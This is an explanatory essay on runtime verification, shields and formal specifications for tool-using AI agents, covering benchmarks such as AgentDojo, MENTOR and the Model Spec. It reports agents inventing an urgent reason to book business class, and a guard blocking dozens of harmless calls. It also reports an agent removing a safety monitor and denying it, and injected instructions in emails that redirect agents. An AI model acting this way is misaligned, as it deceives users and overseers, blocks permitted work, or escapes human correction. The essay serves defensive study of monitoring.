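Xiao and colleagues got weaker results in a second test, where they applied the same contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from 23 models and detected 75%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they detected only 55% of 95 unsafe runs, which is hard to reconcile with the 98% in the live test. They attribute the missed violations to requirements that the contracts don't cover, since correcting the most important predicate raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points.

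They also graded recordings from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. There was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. In nearly all its successful runs, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A yes-or-no score gives this formatting violation the same weight as an unauthorized refund. When they left out that rule, the model completed 19 to 59% of tasks in all four attempts without a violation, depending on the domain.

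### Guiding the agent through a procedure

Blocking a call doesn't help an agent that can't find an alternative. In one flight-booking task, a guard based on a language model blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it required a user confirmation that the handbook didn't require for this task. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines blocking with advice on the next step.

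Language models first translate a whole handbook into LTL formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. A program then solves a game between the agent and its environment, as is done to build a shield for a car, to find the calls that would make a violation unavoidable. The solution also identifies calls that make progress on unfinished duties.

In their example, a handbook requires employees to check the distance before booking a trip, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only for urgent trips when no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class flight from Toronto to Chicago.

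| Proposed call | Response |
|---|---|
| Book a train | Blocked, with advice to check the distance first |
| Check the distance | Allowed (700 km, so flying is permitted) |
| Book business class | Blocked, with advice to book economy |
| Book economy | Allowed |
| Finish | Allowed, because the booking is confirmed |

Without a shield, agents in this situation often made up an urgent reason. MENTOR accepts only a reason that appears in the user's request.

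The main test used MANTRA, a benchmark from the same researchers. A task counts as successful only if the agent completes it while following the handbook in all five attempts. The table shows three of the four domains.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini: alone / with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5: alone / with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (e.g. installing software) | 62% / 77% | 64% / 72% |
| Retail | 21% / 40% | 23% / 26% |
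| Airline | 34% / 61% | 55% / 64% |

With about 50 tasks per domain, the smaller differences could be due to chance. The gains were often larger on AgentOrca, a benchmark by other researchers. For example, the small model Qwen3-8B went from 37% to 80% on banking tasks. MENTOR added little time per call, and a handbook has to be translated only once.

MENTOR depends on one set of language models to write its formulas and on another model to convert the user's request and free-text results into predicates while the agent is working. Anand and colleagues say that nothing guarantees a correct translation into formulas. When a weaker model wrote them, the share of operations tasks that Qwen3-8B completed in all three attempts fell from 64% to 34%. The guarantee on duties is also limited. MENTOR blocks the agent from finishing while a duty is open, but in the MANTRA tests it stopped doing so after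 25 calls.

### What the log records

All these systems depend on the log. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor can check from existing logs. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which combines time limits with statements such as "for every payee". Their logs came mainly from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads, and STAC, a benchmark of attacks made of several tool calls that each look ordinary.

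Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or transferring money. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo runs without an attack. The researchers consider this good enough to select runs for human review, but not to block tool calls.

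The problem was the benchmark rather than the logic. Each AgentDojo run contains a single user message, so the user never has a chance to approve anything. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore flags every transfer, and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts. In τ-bench, where users keep talking to the agent, they gave permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs.

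Where the log contained more information, a more specific rule worked better. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, they replaced the general rule with one that flags only transfers to unknown payees:

G( transfer(p) → O known_payee(p) )

| Rule for transfers | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Requires approval | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Requires a known payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |

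There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but in a larger set of 700 such runs from many models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

The log also has to be trustworthy, since it can contain text from an attacker. Kekatos and colleagues found their first definition of a known payee too permissive, so they changed it to accept only payees returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. This stopped the manipulation they tested without changing the figures in the table. The two definitions gave identical verdicts on logs without manipulation, so a test without an attacker couldn't have revealed the weakness.

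They conclude that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the trace records as on what the language can express. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of the data, an approval number, and the state before and after the call. None of the attack benchmarks they examined recorded times, so they could test a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" only on logs they had written themselves.

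An approval in the log may also be weaker evidence than it appears. In the Agent-C tests, the agent recorded the customer's approval by calling a special tool, so the log contained the agent's report of the approval. A developer could instead record the approval directly from the customer's reply.

The choice of tools affects the log too. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a copy of a certain file unless the agent has since rewritten it. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the log shows each step. If it has only a general command line, each entry is a string of text, and the rule can only approximate what its writer meant.

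*LEANGUARD* (2026) addresses errors in the checker itself. It accepts as evidence the earlier events in its log and the current contents of the database, but not text in tool outputs. Its developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the checking program returns "true" exactly when the log satisfies the formula. This proof doesn't show that the formula matches the handbook.

### Harm that tool-call rules miss

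A rule can restrict whom an agent emails, but it can't generally determine whether the email is true or gives dangerous advice. Much of the harm in R-Judge, a collection of agent records, lies in such text. The five general rules by Kekatos and colleagues flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe records, probably because its contracts followed R-Judge's own list of risks and could match patterns in text. Xiao and colleagues still recommend a separate check of content. Of the AgentDojo attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call.

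A checker that sees only the agent's logged calls can miss changes to the data. In one run that VIGIL misjudged, the agent called a script that created an archive and deleted the original file. The rules required an integrity check between these two steps, but the log contained only the call to the script. Li and colleagues suggest recording more of what happens in the environment where scripts run. Other people and programs can also change the data. Agent-C relies on nothing else modifying the database while it checks a call, so a busy shop would have to prevent such changes by other means.

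**Harm from individually permitted steps.** According to *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a single tool call rarely violates a rule, and violations come from combinations of calls. Temporal rules can forbid a combination, but only if someone has thought of it. Some rules also need a more expressive logic than first-order temporal logic. The paper's example is rules about where data may be stored when folders sit inside other folders or systems and the agent can move them.

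*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, a system that checks an agent's whole plan before the first tool call. This can reveal a forbidden combination of calls earlier, but it still requires a written rule. In a skill package from the chip company NVIDIA, Li and colleagues found instructions for submitting computing jobs that set no limit on retries. Jobs were resubmitted repeatedly after failed evaluations, and NVIDIA acknowledged that the cost was a real concern. Each submission was permitted, though a retry limit would have been easy to enforce if the documentation had included one.

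## Why general conduct is harder to specify than driving

Rules on tool calls cover single steps, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file, but a company may also give an agent a whole job, such as running an online shop that sells refurbished phones. Driving has, at least in part, a small set of actions, a usable model of how the world responds, measurable predicates, a settled code of rules and a safe fallback, while running the shop lacks most of these.

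### A car and a shop

A driving policy outputs steering and a pedal position, and SanDRA had only 12 manoeuvres to check. The shop's agent writes emails, product listings and code. A list of allowed tools limits which functions the agent can call, but not what it writes. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 50-word email could be written in 10²⁰⁰ ways, though nearly all would be nonsense. The agent might also hire contractors or start other agents, whose actions may not appear in its log.

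Equations of motion predict where a car will be in two seconds, and limits on acceleration restrict what other drivers can do in that time. No similar limits apply to customers: if the agent raises a price by 10%, sales might hardly change, or an angry post might spread and halve them. A reachable set that covered every possible reaction would include bankruptcy after almost any action, so a shield that relied on it would block nearly all of them.

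Predicates are even harder to specify. Suppose the owner tells the agent not to deceive customers. This could mean that the agent makes no false statement, that no customer ends up with a false belief, or that the agent never intends to create one. The table shows whether the agent breaks the rule under each definition.

| What happens | False statement | False belief | Intent to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
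| To reassure a buyer, the agent truthfully writes "no returns so far" about a model it first sold yesterday | no | yes | yes |
| It copies a wrong battery figure from the supplier | yes | yes | no |
| A customer misreads an accurate listing | no | yes | no |
| A customer sees through a lie about stock levels | yes | no | yes |

No two definitions agree on all four cases. A program could check the first definition if it had a reliable record of the facts. The second depends on what customers believe, and the third on the agent's purposes, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. EU consumer law uses another test, roughly whether a practice is likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

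Traffic law is vague in places, but drivers know which code applies, courts have interpreted it for decades, and schedules of fines give some idea of how serious each violation is. The shop's agent has to follow the owner's instructions, the sales platform's terms, and the consumer, tax and privacy laws of every country it ships to. Much of what people expect from a decent shopkeeper isn't written in any of these.

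A car can usually stop safely, but an agent that stops partway through a task can cause harm. If the shop's agent takes payment for 300 phones at €200 each and stops before ordering them, its customers have paid €60,000 and have no phones. OpenAI (2025) addresses this problem in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec requires the agreed scope of any autonomous work to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting. Before irreversible steps, the model should also prepare for an abrupt shutdown, for example by backing up data and documenting how to reverse what it has done.

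A developer could turn part of this into a formula:

G( cash ≥ value_of_unshipped_orders )

If the shop holds only its customers' €60,000 and the agent tries to spend €45,000 of it on advertising, a shield blocks the payment. The agent may take a step only if it could still refund everyone afterwards, just as a car may make a manoeuvre only if it would still have a fail-safe trajectory. The shop therefore needs other money to buy its stock. The rule also covers only harm that a refund can repair, so it would not stop the agent from sending an email that reveals a customer's address.

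### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think formal guarantees can extend well beyond driving. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which requires three components:

- a **world model**, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions;
- a **safety specification**, which defines acceptable outcomes;
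- a **verifier**, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The car-following proofs already have this form, with equations of motion as the world model and a minimum gap as the specification. The world model needs only the detail that the specification requires. For the shop's refund rule, that means a model of payments, not of what customers will post online.

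The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. Its original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers".

The programme's methods and aims have since changed. In November 2025 ARIA dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research. It had expected to fund a dedicated team to develop the necessary AI capabilities, but now expected many of them to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). Under the current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the £18 million set aside for that research goes to tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers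 is less likely than before and wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are correct. The projects' targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

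Specifications are easier to write for the problems these projects address. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory doesn't show that the agent using it treats customers honestly. It could, however, rule out a software bug that would let the agent escape its shield.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world model is the weak point of formal verification. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson doubts that, even with such rules, software could get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees for AI in the real world. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

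Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that some proposals would in effect need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other safety work, partly because a developer that builds only verified tools would compete with others that build generally capable AI.

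One reply is to choose narrower domains. Nobody can write down all the ways a new molecule might harm a human body, but engineers already have good models of electricity grids, and Ammann lists grid balancing among the intended applications. This works for the grid, but much of Dickson's point still holds, because an agent with an open-ended job doesn't stay in one domain.

Another reply is to accept a probability instead of a proof. Suppose a verifier shows that violations have a probability of at most one in a million according to the world model, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. If they know nothing about what would happen in that case, the overall bound is

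0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The guarantee is about 1%, and a proof a thousand times stronger would barely change it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a distribution over several world models, which can represent some of this doubt. But somebody has to choose the weights, and an effect missing from every model gets no weight.

Ammann also suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This suits tasks in which inaction is harmful, but the result depends on when the comparison starts. Once the shop has taken payment for 300 phones, doing nothing is certain to harm its customers, so almost any action would meet the limit. To prevent this, engineers would have to compare the agent's whole plan with never opening the shop.

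Other critics argue that the goal is impossible in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one that people assume to be safe, and an AGI as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability.

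The conflict can arise from a sentence that refers to itself, such as "This system will never assert this sentence." If the system asserts it, the sentence is false. A safe system therefore never asserts it, which makes it true. A person who trusts the system can work this out and say so, but the system can't. The result depends on the word "always" in the definition of AGI, since a system could fail on every sentence of this kind and still run a shop better than any person.

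Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that if popular summaries of their paper were right, formal verification in general would be in doubt too. Such results show that no single program can give the right answer for every possible system. Engineers can still prove properties of a particular system, especially if they designed it to make the proof easy.

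### What better theorem proving would change

AI can already do much of the work of writing programs and proofs. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proofs suit AI particularly well because they are hard to find but easy to check. An AI system can propose any barrier certificate, and a small, trusted program accepts it only if it meets the conditions, so a wrong proposal wastes only some computing time.

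No such checker exists for a specification, because only people can decide whether a formula expresses what they want. Ammann therefore expects that, as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully.

A strong theorem prover would still help them do this. If the shop's owner chose the definition "no false statements", the prover could return "no returns so far" as a sentence that complies, and the owner might then realize that the definition is too weak. The prover works out a consequence of the formula, but the owner has to decide that it is unacceptable. Ammann's programme funds tools for this kind of review, which search for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. It leaves the choice of acceptable risks to the people affected.

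A bad specification also does more harm when the AI is stronger. An agent that can search through millions of true sentences for the ones that sell the most phones will probably find many that mislead customers as badly as "no returns so far", and each would have a valid proof of compliance.

### Which parts of the Model Spec could become formulas

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values the document is now organized around: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook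 around five core values* that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that the revision left the red lines unchanged and the "chain of command", which ranks instructions by their source, fundamentally the same. Mowshowitz still regards the Spec as a set of rules for action, unlike Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character.

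Some of these rules are close to being formulas already. The table combines provisions from the 2025 and 2026 versions.

| Provision | What a program could check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the agreed scope | Tools, time and money | Conditions in free text |
| Follow the chain of command | Who sent each instruction | Whether two instructions conflict |
| Don't get around limits by delegating | Total spending and tool calls of all the agents involved | Whether a request to another person is a way around a ban |
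| Limit side effects | Whether a tool's action is on a list of irreversible ones | Whether the effect is proportionate |
| Support human oversight | Whether the monitor is still running | Whether the model has explained its actions fully |
| Be honest, support human agency, act with care | Very little | Nearly everything |

The first row needs hardly any translation. OpenAI recommended in 2025 that developers record each scope in a form with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, and the model proposes a limit of $4,000 and 24 hours. As a formula, the scope is

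G( tool ∈ allowed_tools ∧ time ≤ latest_time ∧ total_cost ≤ max_cost )

If the model has spent $2,800 and tries to book a $1,500 flight, a shield can block the booking with simple arithmetic.

Mowshowitz notes that the revision moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the user level. Users can now waive it explicitly, so a checker has to determine whether a message such as "just get it done" counts as a waiver.

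The oversight row has a recent example. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed a week before the revision that an agent had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A program on a separate computer could detect the removal without relying on the agent's account.

The last row is the hardest to turn into formulas. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that "be honest" is not a complete decision procedure. The Spec therefore adds more specific guidance, such as being polite without telling white lies, and gives examples of compliant and non-compliant answers. OpenAI compares this with how case law fills in a constitution. But case law does so mostly through hard cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers.

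Without predicates, OpenAI uses a language model to measure compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test conversations written for 225 clauses of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and a short note on what compliance means in that case. It scores the answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

OpenAI's models scored between 72% (GPT-4o) and 89% (GPT-5 Thinking). GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, so the grades may be biased towards its own reading of the Spec, although Guo and Wolfe checked the grading notes against human-labelled answers. The results also show little about any single clause, because each has fewer than three conversations on average. A model that passed three out of three independent tests could still fail up to 63% of the time, at 95% confidence. Guo and Wolfe call the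 results a low-resolution view and put more weight on comparisons between models than on the absolute scores. The published tests don't cover agents yet.

### Law as the specification

Developers could use the law instead of a company's values, since the law has public texts and courts to interpret them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. It focuses on agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, and could therefore commit many of the same crimes. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before entrusting them with public power.

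Laws impose duties on persons, and an AI agent isn't one, so the proposal first has to deal with this gap. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling AI to follow the law with telling cows to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties without the full rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, critically reviews this idea and looks for similar existing legal forms, including one in Spanish law. For testing, a developer can avoid this problem by asking whether an action would be illegal if a human did it.

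That question is easy for some laws. EU law generally gives online sellers 14 days to refund a customer who cancels a purchase. Leaving aside the seller's right to wait for the goods, the rule is

G( cancels(order) → F[0,14 days] refund(order) )

Other laws depend on facts that aren't in the agent's log. Competition law prohibits rival shops from agreeing on prices, but it generally allows a shop to watch a rival's prices and match them. The same prices can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on whether the shops agreed on them. Fraud usually requires intent, and courts have no established way to determine what an AI agent intended. Negligence depends on whether somebody took reasonable care, which a court decides afterwards, often with evidence that nobody had at the time. Even good lawyers may only be able to estimate how a court would rule.

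A checker can return "?" in such cases and refer the action to a person. That is practical for a few contracts a week, but not for every message to a customer. The alternative is a formula stricter than the law, just as a manufacturer can require a larger following distance than the courts do. The shop's owner could forbid all contact with competitors, which rules out an agreement on prices but also prevents some lawful cooperation. The owner could also prevent deception by letting the agent send only fixed descriptions that are filled in from a verified product database and individually approved by a person. A program can check this rule completely. But if a customer asks whether a phone would suit her 80-year-old father, the agent can only send her the specifications.
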